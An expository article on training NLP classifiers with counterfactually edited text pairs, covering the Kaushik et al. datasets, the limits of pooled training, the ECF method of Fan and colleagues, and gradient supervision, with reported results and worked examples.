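# Paired-consistency and contrastive objectives for training on counterfactual text pairs

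## Edited text pairs and ordinary training on them

A counterfactual pair is a text together with a minimally edited version of it. Researchers in natural language processing write such pairs to train and test text classifiers, which are models that give each text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Some edits change the correct label, and others leave it unchanged. In both cases, the few words that differ provide information about what decides the label, which neither text provides alone. The usual way of training on edited texts treats each text as a separate example, so it does not use this information. Paired-consistency and contrastive objectives are training losses (quantities that training tries to make small) that compare a model's responses to the two texts in a pair.

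Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, give an example from the film website IMDb. A reviewer had high hopes for a film despite a bad review in the newspaper. The original, labelled negative, continues with "I was extremely tolerant" and ends with "I felt quite sick by the end". The edited version replaces "tolerant" with "amused" and "sick" with "happy", keeps every other word, and is labelled positive. Both versions mention the bad review, so the word "bad" does not distinguish them.

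A classifier can do well on ordinary reviews and fail on edits like this one. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained a linear classifier on 1,707 IMDb reviews. This kind of classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. It correctly labelled 80.0% of unseen reviews but only 51.0% of the edited versions of those reviews, which is about chance. Part of the failure comes from treating genre words as signs of sentiment. In a follow-up, *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) point out that "horror" was among the classifier's most negative words and "romance" among its most positive, although both name a genre and express no opinion.

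For example, suppose a classifier gives "horror" a weight of −1.5, "dull" −0.5 and "gripping" +0.5, and labels a text negative when the total is below zero. It correctly labels "a dull horror film" negative, with a score of −2.0. Changing "dull" to "gripping" raises the score to −1.0, but the classifier now wrongly labels the text negative because "horror" outweighs "gripping".

### Causal and spurious features, and two types of edit

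A causal feature is a part of the text that bears on the correct label wherever the text comes from, as "excellent" and "awful" do in reviews of films, restaurants or hair dryers. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) makes the same distinction but uses "robust" instead of "causal" for features whose relation to the label stays fixed when the data change. The training data alone can't show which features are causal, since both types predict the label there. The word "causal" is also used more loosely here than in statistics. One can say that the words of a review make a label correct, or that the reviewer's opinion produced the words, and Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues work through both readings.

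A label-flipping edit changes the correct label, as when "sick" becomes "happy". Done well, it alters causal features and leaves the spurious ones alone. A label-preserving edit keeps the same label correct. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton give an example from earlier work on gender bias, in which the only change to a sentence about a doctor in a hurry is from "he" to "she". The swap should not affect any label unrelated to gender. Replacing "horror" with "romance" in the invented review above would also preserve the label.

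### The dataset of edited reviews and sentence pairs

Most experiments on counterfactual pairs use the data that Kaushik and colleagues collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Every edit flips the label. For the film reviews, the researchers excluded the longest fifth of IMDb's training reviews and drew 2,500 at random from the rest, half of them positive. Two workers edited each review. The researchers told them to make a small number of changes, keep the text coherent and ensure that the new label described it accurately, adding, "Do not change any portions of the passage unnecessarily." The researchers inspected the results, rejected about 2% of them, and found no acceptable edit for 60 of the reviews. For each of the others they picked one edit at random, which left 2,440 pairs: 1,707 for training, 245 for validation (choosing settings and deciding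 when to stop) and 488 for testing.

To flip a review's label, some workers swapped adjectives, so that a "thoroughly captivating" film became "thoroughly mind numbing". Others changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, or put a phrase in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. Two workers who edited the same review mostly changed different words. Their edits overlapped by 25.5% on average, falling from 41.6% in the shortest reviews to 16.2% in the longest. An edit therefore shows one sufficient way to change the label, and may leave other causal features in the review untouched.

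The other half of the dataset covers natural language inference, in which a classifier labels how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. For the premise "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise," the hypothesis "The man wears glasses" is an entailment and "The man has no glasses" is a contradiction. "The man wears bifocals" is neutral because the glasses could be of another type.

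The originals come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, used photograph captions as premises and asked crowdworkers to write one hypothesis for each label. This procedure introduced spurious features. Gardner and colleagues cite the finding that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appear in SNLI's contradiction examples but almost never in its entailment examples. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises, and it reached 69.0% accuracy, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label.

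In one task, workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels while the premise stayed fixed. In a second task, workers rewrote the premise and kept the hypothesis fixed, so each original has four edits. Three other workers checked each edit's label, the researchers settled disagreements, and about 9% of the data was dropped. The training set contains 1,666 originals and 6,664 edits. Because the edited premises pair the same hypothesis with all three labels, a classifier cannot determine the label of these items from the hypothesis alone.

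The collection cost $10,778.14, at 65 cents per revision and 15 cents per check, and workers spent about five minutes on each review. Others have since used a language model to make the edits. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) prompts the model for "minimal edits to flip the sentiment prediction", much like the crowdworkers' instructions. However, the prompt starts from the model's own classification of the review, whereas the workers started from a known label.

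### Cross-entropy loss, batches and shuffling

A neural classifier turns a text into a representation, which is a vector of numbers. From the representation it computes a logit for each class, a raw score that can take any value, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For a review, logits of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so here it is 0.13 if the review is positive and 2.13 if it is negative. The loss is therefore much larger when the classifier gives a high probability to the wrong label than when it gives a high probability to the correct one.

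Training adjusts the model to lower the average of this loss over all $N$ training texts:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a text, $y_i$ its correct label and $p$ the model's probability. At each training step, the program takes a batch of texts, computes the loss on them and its gradient (the direction of parameter change that would increase the loss fastest), and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. It normally shuffles the texts between passes through the data so the batches differ each time. Kaushik and colleagues used batches of 16 when they trained BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of general text.

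Pooled training adds the edited texts to the training set, shuffles everything and minimises the ordinary loss on each text alone. With 1,707 original reviews and as many edits in random order, an original lands in the same batch of 16 as its own edit about once in 230 times. Even then, each term in the loss depends on a single text. Scrambling the record of which edit came from which original would leave the loss $L$ unchanged for every setting of the model's parameters, so minimising $L$ cannot use the information in that record, which is called the pairing signal. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, argue that shuffling discards valuable information, because the relation between two texts is a form of supervision that the labels of single texts do not provide.

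Pooled training still benefits substantially from the edits because they balance the data. A worker who turns a negative horror review into a positive one leaves the word "horror" in place, so the pool contains it once under each label. Across the pool, genre stops predicting sentiment, and the classifier's weight on it shrinks. Pooled training raised the linear classifier's accuracy from 51.0% to 87.3% on edited reviews and from 80.0% to 83.7% on unedited reviews.

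### In-distribution and out-of-distribution testing

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. It cannot expose a spurious feature found throughout that source, because the feature predicts labels as well in the test set as it did in training. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from another source. For a classifier trained on IMDb, Kaushik and colleagues used Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts, which rarely mention film genres. For one trained on SNLI, the usual choice is the Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI). According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), SNLI takes its premises from one collection of image captions, while MNLI uses nine sources of written and spoken English.

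Test sets labelled "out-of-distribution" vary in difficulty. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) count SST-2, which also consists of film reviews, among their out-of-distribution sets for sentiment. For natural language inference, they average MNLI with three sets built to stress a model through negation, spelling errors and heavy word overlap between premise and hypothesis. One unusual test set can shift such an average.

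Accuracy on edited reviews can overstate the robustness of models trained on edits, because edited reviews have their own distribution. The linear classifier that Kaushik and colleagues trained only on edited reviews scored 91.2% on other edited reviews but 58.3% on originals, and BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. When a method trained on edited reviews does well on edited test reviews, part of the gain may come from learning how crowdworkers edit. Out-of-distribution accuracy is therefore a better guide to robustness.

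Pair consistency, the share of pairs on which the model gets both members right, is stricter than accuracy on the originals or the edits alone. Gardner and colleagues tested BERT on IMDb reviews edited by researchers rather than crowdworkers. BERT classified 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edits correctly, but got both members right in only 77.8% of the pairs. People scored 94.3% on a sample of the originals and 93.9% on a sample of the edits, so the edited reviews are not simply harder to judge.

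### More texts, edited texts, paired batching and a paired loss

When a method trained on counterfactual pairs beats a plain classifier, any of four additions may explain the improvement, and each needs its own comparison.

| What the method adds | What changes in training | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| More texts | The training set is larger | The same type of text, in a smaller set |
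| Edited texts | Part of the set consists of edits of the rest | An equally large set of unedited texts |
| Paired batching | Each original shares a batch with its edits | The same texts and loss, in shuffled batches |
| Paired loss | A loss term takes in both members of a pair together | The same texts in paired batches, with cross-entropy alone |

To test whether the gain came simply from having more text, Kaushik and colleagues also trained on 3,400 unedited reviews, the same number as the originals and edits combined. The linear classifier then classified 54.3% of edited reviews correctly, compared with 87.3% when trained on the originals and edits, so the larger amount of text explains little of the gain on edited reviews.

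Paired batching changes the individual training steps but not the average loss over the whole set. Take a linear classifier whose probability for "positive" is 0.5 on both "a dull horror film" and "a gripping horror film". For a word in a positive text, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the word's weight is $p - 1$, here −0.5; for a word in a negative text it is $p$, here +0.5. If both texts are in one batch, the two contributions to "horror" cancel and its weight does not change, while the weight of "gripping" rises and that of "dull" falls. In separate batches, the weight of "horror" rises at one step and falls at another. Experiments are needed to tell whether this difference matters in a large network.

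A paired loss needs both members of a pair in the same batch, so adding one to pooled training usually means adding paired batching too. The main sentiment experiment of Teney and colleagues compares training without edits, pooled training, and pooled training plus a paired loss, but has no run with paired batching alone. Qiu and colleagues separate paired batching from the added loss by training with shuffled and with paired batches, each with and without a contrastive loss added to cross-entropy. The contrastive loss draws representations of same-label texts together and pushes those of different-label texts apart. It compares all the texts in a batch, so it can also run on shuffled batches. However, a shuffled batch rarely contains both an original and its edit, so the contrastive loss reliably works as a paired loss only with paired batches.

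Pooled training provides two of the additions, more texts and edited texts, but not the other two. This is often enough to help with sentiment, but Joshi and He found that in natural language inference, a model trained this way can do worse than one trained on ordinary data when tested on types of edit missing from its training set.

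## What pooled training overlooks, and two constraints meant to recover it

Pooled training can teach a classifier to ignore causal features that the edits leave unchanged. Joshi and He give an example in which an SNLI premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The premise entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something." A worker can turn this entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, "two" occurs equally often under both labels, and a classifier that gives each word a weight learns to give "two" none. The same balancing rightly removed the weight on "horror" in film reviews, but here it removes a causal feature. The classifier therefore fails on pairs in which "two" becomes "three", although ordinary data might have taught it to use the number.

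### Complete and incomplete edits in a linear model

Joshi and He put the argument in mathematical form by replacing words with numbers. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example consists of a vector of causal features $x_r$ and a vector of spurious features $x_s$, both normally distributed around means whose sign depends on the label:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, \sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, \sigma_s^2 I)$$

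The lengths of $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ determine how strongly each group of features is associated with the label. At test time $\mu_s$ may change, while $\mu_r$ stays the same. The classifier is a weight vector $w$, fitted by least squares on unlimited data to predict $y$ as $w^T x$. Fitting it to the original data gives $\hat{w} = \mathrm{Cov}(x,x)^{-1}\mu$, with $\mu = [\mu_r, \mu_s]$, which puts weight on the spurious features. The target classifier is $w_{\text{inv}} = [\Sigma_r^{-1}\mu_r, 0]$, where $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance matrix of the causal features. It makes the best use of the causal features and ignores the spurious ones. The error of any other classifier is the average squared difference between its predictions and those of $w_{\text{inv}}$.

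An edit adds a vector to the example and reverses the label. The ideal edit leaves $x_s$ alone and shifts the causal features by $-2y\mu_r$. For a positive example, this moves the centre of the causal features from $\mu_r$ to $-\mu_r$, the centre for negative examples. Joshi and He derive this shift as the one that makes the reversed label most probable. The original and its edit have the same $x_s$ but opposite labels, so the spurious features are uncorrelated with the label in the pooled data. Least squares therefore gives them zero weight and recovers $w_{\text{inv}}$ exactly.

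Suppose the edits change some of the causal features, $x_{r1}$, but not the others, $x_{r2}$. Like $x_s$, $x_{r2}$ appears unchanged under both labels, and nothing in the pooled data distinguishes the two. Least squares gives both zero weight, so $\hat{w}_{\text{inc}} = [\Sigma_{r1}^{-1}\mu_{r1}, 0, 0]$.

Real workers differ in which features they leave unchanged. In the linear model, if a share $q$ of the pairs flips a given causal feature and the rest leave it unchanged, the feature's covariance with the label across the pool is $q$ times its covariance in the originals. A feature that one worker in ten edits therefore keeps a tenth of its signal. Collecting more varied edits raises $q$, but collecting more pairs edited in the same ways does not.

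Qiu and colleagues make the same argument for cross-entropy with a one-layer classifier, so it does not depend on least squares. Within a pair, the changed features have opposite signs in the two texts, so raising their weight separates the texts quickly. Raising the weight on an unchanged feature moves both scores in the same direction. The two texts' contributions to that weight's gradient cancel whenever the classifier's probabilities of "positive" for them add up to one, as happened with "horror" when both reviews shared a batch.

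### When incomplete edits are worse than none

Incomplete edits have a benefit, since they remove the spurious features, and a cost, since they also remove the unedited causal ones. Proposition 1 in Joshi and He's article states when the cost exceeds the benefit. It assumes unit variances, causal and spurious means both of length 1, and test data in which the spurious features have no relation to the label. Under these assumptions the classifier fitted to the originals alone has an error of 1/6. Write $a = \|\mu_{r1}\|^2$ for the share of the causal signal that the edits cover. Joshi and He calculate the error after incomplete edits as

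$$\ell(\hat{w}_{\text{inc}}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a}{1+a} - a$$

This exceeds 1/6 when $a < (1+\sqrt{13})/6 \approx 0.768$. By this calculation, pooled training beats training on the originals only when edits cover more than three quarters of the causal signal.

The threshold is too high because the last term of the formula omits a correlation. The edited and unedited causal features are independent once the label is known, but both take their sign from the label, so they are correlated across the whole dataset. With that correlation included, the error is $(1-a)/(2(1+a))$ and the threshold falls to 0.5. At $a = 0.6$ the published formula gives an error of 0.275 and the corrected one gives 0.125, so only the corrected formula implies that the edits help. Proposition 1 still holds in substance, since incomplete edits can do more harm than good, but the edits need to cover half the causal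 signal rather than three quarters. They must cover more when the spurious features are weaker. If $\|\mu_s\|^2$ is 0.25 instead of 1, the corrected threshold is 0.8.

In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik and colleagues had already used a linear Gaussian model to explain why edited data help. They proposed testing whether a set of words is causal by adding noise. Noise in causal words should lower accuracy both in and out of domain, while noise in the other words should raise it out of domain. Joshi and He present their analysis as a complement to this work. They accept that the words workers edit are causal and add that workers edit too few kinds of causal words.

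### Seen and unseen types of edit

To test the idea on real text, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits into six types using rules. Lexical edits swap a few words for others of the same part of speech, and "resemantic" edits replace a short phrase without changing the sentence structure. The other four types change a negation, change a quantity, insert words, or delete words. Only the lexical, insertion and resemantic types had enough examples for training. For each of these, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on more text, on 700 originals and their 700 edits, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The baseline was RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. Each test set contains originals and edits of a single type.

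| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Resemantic | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertion edits | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on lexical edits raised accuracy on lexical edits by 4.5 points and lowered it on each of the other types by three to six points. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negations by 14 points. Training on resemantic edits did not follow this pattern, which Joshi and He attribute to the breadth of the category, since replacing a phrase often includes replacing a word. That does not explain why the model trained on resemantic edits did slightly worse than the baseline on those same edits.

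A check in the appendix weakens part of this result. When Joshi and He repeated the comparison with five samples of the training data, the baseline's accuracy fell on every edit type, and the model trained on lexical edits beat it on all six, for example by 74.0% to 71.4% on insertions. The model trained on insertions still trailed the baseline on lexical edits (71.1% to 75.1%) and on negations (57.8% to 66.8%), though the negation test set has only 80 examples. So a model reliably gains most on the type of edit it was trained on, but whether it does worse than the baseline on the other types depends on the type and the sample. The losses also mostly disappeared when Joshi and He used 7,000 training examples, only a tenth of them edits, and the model trained on insertions then matched the baseline on negations, at 77.3%.

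They ran a similar experiment on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. A model trained only on the edited questions did no better than random guessing, so they included 683 edits in a training set of 9,427 questions. Including lexical edits improved accuracy on every type of edit. On insertions, which the model had not seen in training, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 66.8%. Including negation edits lowered accuracy on lexical edits from 65.8% to 63.2%. Training on one type of edit can therefore also improve accuracy on unseen types, by more than the linear model would suggest.

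The clearest support for this account comes from varying the mix of edit types. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 SNLI examples while adding types one at a time, starting with insertions. Accuracy on MNLI, the out-of-distribution test, rose as the number of types grew.

### Edited data against the same amount of ordinary data

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether ordinary examples would work as well as paid edits. They compared three training sets: the roughly 8,300 SNLI originals and edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected, random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and the 1,700 originals without their edits. They trained RoBERTa 20 times in each round, varying the learning rate, batch size and random seed, and used five different samples for the ordinary-data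 condition.

On MNLI, training on the edited set gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on an ordinary sample the same size as the edited set. Huang and colleagues suggest the gain over the originals came from more varied wording. The originals contain 21,500 distinct four-word sequences, the edited set 42,500 and the ordinary sample 60,200. A minimal edit repeats most of its original, so it adds fewer new phrases than a fresh example would. They conclude that if workers take about as long to edit an example as to write one, crowdsourced edits have no obvious value as training data, though they remain useful for testing.

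The model trained on edits also did worse than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone on a test that appends "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change whether the hypothesis is true, but it adds a negation word, and negation words in SNLI often signal contradiction. Joshi and He trace the drop to the edited data, where contradictions make up a larger share of the hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" than they do in the originals. Inserting "not" is an easy way to produce a contradiction, so edits meant to break one spurious correlation strengthened another. On the same test, their RoBERTa scored 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on an equal number of ordinary examples.

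Joshi and He also found that the value of edits depends on dataset size. Below about 2,000 examples, edited SNLI data gave higher accuracy on MNLI than the same amount of ordinary data. Above that, ordinary data did better, consistent with Huang and colleagues' result with 8,300 examples. As the dataset grows, ordinary examples keep adding new causal features, while the workers' edits repeat the same few types. Pretraining also reduces the benefit. BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, and RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data.

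### The myopia account

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this fault "myopia": a model trained on edited pairs uses the features that editors changed and leaves out the other causal features. They analyse it with Fisher's linear discriminant, which separates two classes along the direction where their means are farthest apart relative to the spread within each class. Its weight blocks are $\Phi_e$ for edited causal features, $\Phi_u$ for unedited causal features and $\Phi_r$ for spurious features. The robust classifier is $[\Phi_e, \Phi_u, 0]$. Training on the originals gives $[\Phi_e, \Phi_u, \Phi_r]$, while training on the edited pairs gives $[\Phi_e, 0, 0]$.

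How close each of these comes to the robust classifier depends on the angle between the two weight vectors. A cosine of 1 means that they point in the same direction:

$$\cos\theta_{\text{orig}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{|\Phi_r|^2}{|\Phi_e|^2 + |\Phi_u|^2}}}, \qquad \cos\theta_{\text{edit}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{|\Phi_u|^2}{|\Phi_e|^2}}}$$

If the edited, unedited and spurious weights have squared lengths of 1, 1 and 0.5, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.89$ for the original data and $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ for the edited data, so the edits make the classifier worse. If the squared length of the unedited weights is 0.1 instead, the edits make it better, with a cosine of 0.83 for the original data and 0.95 for the edited data. The two cosines are equal when that squared length is about 0.37.

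Fan and colleagues use this to explain why edits have helped more with sentiment than with inference. They argue that a review contains relatively few causal features, so an edit changes most of them, while a sentence pair contains many. Their claim about reviews is doubtful for single reviews, since two workers who edited the same review mostly changed different words, but it is more plausible for the whole dataset. Together, thousands of workers' edits cover most of the common words of praise and blame, and in the linear model a causal feature keeps its signal in proportion to how often workers edit it.

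A mixture of the two classifiers can be better than either, because the one from the originals wrongly includes the spurious weights and the one from the edited pairs wrongly omits the unedited causal weights. The best mixture gives the originals' classifier a share of $|\Phi_u|^2 / (|\Phi_u|^2 + |\Phi_r|^2)$. In the example with squared lengths of 1, 1 and 0.5, that share is two thirds and the cosine rises to 0.91. If the unedited part has a squared length of 0.1 instead, the share is one sixth and the cosine is 0.96.

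### How ECF works

Fan and colleagues train a single classifier instead of mixing two, and they add two constraints to the ordinary loss. They call the method ECF, for extracting more complete causal features.

The dataset-level constraint borrows from invariant risk minimisation, a method that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019 for finding features that predict the label equally well in several environments, meaning sources of data with different distributions. Fan and colleagues treat the originals as one environment and the edits as another. For each environment $\mathcal{E}$ they take the average prediction loss $\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{E}}$ with every output of the model $M$ multiplied by a number $\omega$, and compute the derivative of that loss with respect to $\omega$ at $\omega = 1$:

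$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRM}} = \sum_{\mathcal{E}} \left\| \nabla_{\omega \mid \omega = 1.0}\, \mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{E}}(\omega \cdot M) \right\|^2$$

If the derivative is zero, scaling the model's outputs up or down would not lower the loss in that environment. Suppose a sentiment classifier relies on genre alone, giving romances a score of +1 and horror films −1, and genre agrees with sentiment in 80% of the originals. The edits reverse the sentiment and keep the genre, so the two agree in only 20% of the edits. The derivative is −0.07 on the originals, where slightly larger scores would help, and +0.53 on the edits, where the scores should be much smaller. The penalty is the sum of the squared derivatives, 0.29. Another classifier might rely on a word that agrees with the label in 90% of both sets and give scores of ±2.2, which correspond to a probability of 0.9. Its derivative is zero in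 both environments, so its penalty is also zero.

The penalty therefore discourages reliance on genre, but in the linear model it does not recover the unedited causal features. Like genre, these features correlate positively with the label in the originals and negatively in the edits. Only the edited features have the same relation to the label in both environments. The myopic classifier $[\Phi_e, 0, 0]$ already has a penalty of zero, so adding the penalty to pooled training does not change the solution. The penalty does not provide the benefit that mixing two classifiers does, and any gain from it in a neural network must come from something the linear analysis leaves out.

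The sentence-level constraint compares the two members of a pair directly. Fan and colleagues observe that a network need not represent the spurious parts of an original and its edit in the same way, even when the words are the same. Any difference lets the classifier use those parts. Ideally, the constraint would make the spurious parts of the two representations equal, but a network does not store them separately from the rest, so they use a stand-in.

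The last layer of the classifier holds one vector $h_Y$ for each label, and the logit for that label is the dot product of $h_Y$ with the text's representation $h$. Any representation splits into a part along $h_Y$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$h_{\parallel Y} = \frac{h \cdot h_Y}{|h_Y|^2}\, h_Y, \qquad h_{\perp Y} = h - h_{\parallel Y}$$

The part along the label vector determines the logit, and the part across it has no effect on that logit. Fan and colleagues take the across part as the stand-in for spurious features, because a classifier trained on edited pairs should make little use of either. For an original with representation $h$ and label $Y$, and its edit with representation $h^*$ and label $Y^*$, the penalty is the squared distance between the across parts:

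$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OCD}} = \left\| h_{\perp Y} - h^*_{\perp Y^*} \right\|^2$$

Suppose the label vectors are (1, 0) for positive and (−1, 0) for negative, and that the original has the representation (2, 1) and its edit (−2, 0.4). The parts along the label vectors, 2 and −2, give the two texts opposite labels, and the penalty ignores them. The parts across the label vectors are 1 and 0.4, so the penalty is their squared difference, 0.36, and training pulls them together. With three labels, as in natural language inference, the approximation is rougher, because a part across one label's vector can still affect the logits of the others. The label vectors are also poor guides early in training, but Fan and colleagues expect the classifier and the split to improve together.

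The full loss adds both terms to the ordinary prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_P$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_P + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{IRM}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{OCD}}$$

Fan and colleagues chose the weights so that the terms had the same order of magnitude, and set both to 0.1 for BERT and RoBERTa. They report that accuracy was not very sensitive to the choice.

Only the across-part penalty uses the pairing signal. It subtracts one member of a pair from the other, so changing which edit is matched with which original would change its value. The invariant-risk term depends only on which texts are originals and which are edits, so re-pairing them would leave its value over the whole dataset unchanged. Besides adding the two loss terms, ECF changes pooled training by filling each batch with complete pairs.

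### Results on human edits

Fan and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and a BiLSTM, an older and much smaller type of network, on the human-edited reviews and sentence pairs. The figures below are out-of-distribution accuracy, averaged over SST-2, Amazon and Yelp for sentiment and over the two halves of MNLI for inference.

| Model | Task | Originals only | Pooled training | ECF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
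| BiLSTM | Sentiment | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.3 |
| BERT | Sentiment | 85.4 | 88.4 | 90.1 |
| RoBERTa | Sentiment | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.0 |
| BiLSTM | Inference | 35.5 | 34.7 | 36.2 |
| BERT | Inference | 54.3 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| RoBERTa | Inference | 67.9 | 71.0 | 72.7 |

ECF improved on pooled training in every row, by between 1.2 and 3.7 points, though the BiLSTM's inference scores are close to the 33% that guessing would give. The sentiment gains varied across the datasets that were averaged. For RoBERTa, almost all of the improvement came from SST-2, where accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.6%, while Amazon rose by 0.3 points and Yelp fell by 0.1. BERT instead gained 2.9 points on Amazon and 1.8 on Yelp, and almost nothing on SST-2. A method that recovered a definite set of causal features would probably help the two models on more similar datasets.

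Retraining the baseline can produce differences as large as some of these. Earlier the same year, a shorter account of the method by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, reported the same ECF score for BERT on sentiment, 90.1%, but a pooled-training score of 89.0% instead of 88.4%. The gain was therefore 1.1 points instead of 1.7. On SST-2 alone, the pooled-training score differed by 2.2 points between the two articles, and in the shorter one it was higher than ECF's. Neither article reports the variation across random seeds.

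Qiu and colleagues independently tested ECF on four pretrained models, comparing it with pooled training on the same human edits. They used ten runs per model on sentiment, seven on inference and a partly different group of test sets. ECF raised average out-of-distribution accuracy in five of the eight comparisons. RoBERTa's sentiment accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.0%, close to the gain that Fan and colleagues reported, and BERT's inference accuracy rose from 52.7% to 54.8%. BERT's sentiment accuracy stayed at 86.3%, and the inference accuracy of Sentence-BERT, a variant designed for comparing sentences, fell from 51.6% to 47.6%. ECF helps in some settings, but less consistently than the original results suggest.

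The evidence for each term on its own comes from an ablation on the human-edited sentiment data. Fan and colleagues removed the invariant-risk term and the across-part penalty one at a time, and accuracy fell significantly in most cases across the three models. This suggests that the term using only the grouping contributes something beyond the paired penalty, despite the linear model's prediction. The ablation does not isolate the effect of paired batching, which may account for part of the gain.

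Fan and colleagues also found that RoBERTa, after training on edited pairs, more often labelled positive SST-2 sentences negative, especially those with a complicated structure. For a sentence beginning "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style", RoBERTa trained on the originals predicted positive with a probability of 0.99. Pooled training changed the prediction to negative at 0.52, and ECF changed it back to positive at 0.78. Fan and colleagues attribute the errors to workers mostly changing individual words, which leaves sentence structure among the unedited causal features. ECF got all five of their published examples right, but with less confidence than the model trained on the originals alone. Because Fan and colleagues chose them, the examples illustrate the errors but are weaker evidence of how well ECF corrects them.

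The evidence conflicts on whether edited data are better for training than unedited data. Fan and colleagues report that edited data generally work better than the same amount of unedited data, except for the BiLSTM on inference, but in their shorter account they say only that edited data are not always better. Huang and colleagues found no advantage for RoBERTa on inference. Qiu and colleagues also found none on the matched half of MNLI, where RoBERTa scored 70.4% with either type of data.

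Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about how features and edits are distributed are too idealistic, and that treating causal features as independent ignores how they interact. In "not good", for example, neither word alone decides the label. They also say that ECF needs high-quality edits, which are scarce for complex tasks, although they tried it on machine-generated edits too. Qiu and colleagues use a contrastive loss to address the same fault in pooled training.

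## Aligning the model's gradient with the edit

Three years before Fan and colleagues published ECF, Teney and colleagues put the pairing signal into the loss in a different way. Their method, gradient supervision, compares each edit with the classifier's input gradient. Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. The input gradient is instead the gradient of the model's score with respect to the text's vector, with the parameters held fixed. Each component is the rate at which the score changes as the corresponding component of the vector increases. The input gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, which is the same for every text, while that of a neural network with several layers differs from text to text.

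An edit gives information about what this gradient should be. In one pair from Teney and colleagues, "Great movie, I loved it" becomes "Bad movie, I hated it", "Great editing" becomes "Weak editing", and the other words stay the same. The score for "positive" should rise in the direction from the negative version to the positive one.

### The loss and its derivation

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score for the positive class, $x^+$ and $x^-$ the vectors for the positive and negative texts in a pair, and $g$ the input gradient at either text. The loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the edit:

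$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GS}} = 1 - \frac{g \cdot (x^+ - x^-)}{\|g\|\,\|x^+ - x^-\|}$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GS}}$ is 0 when the model's gradient and the edit vector point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GS}}$, where $\lambda$ is a tunable weight.

The justification is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line. Starting from the positive text,

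$$f(x^-) \approx f(x^+) + g \cdot (x^- - x^+), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(x^+) - f(x^-) \approx g \cdot (x^+ - x^-).$$

The two texts have opposite labels, so the difference on the left should be large. For a gradient of a given length, the right-hand side is largest when the gradient points along the edit. Dividing by the lengths prevents training from increasing the product only by making the gradient longer.

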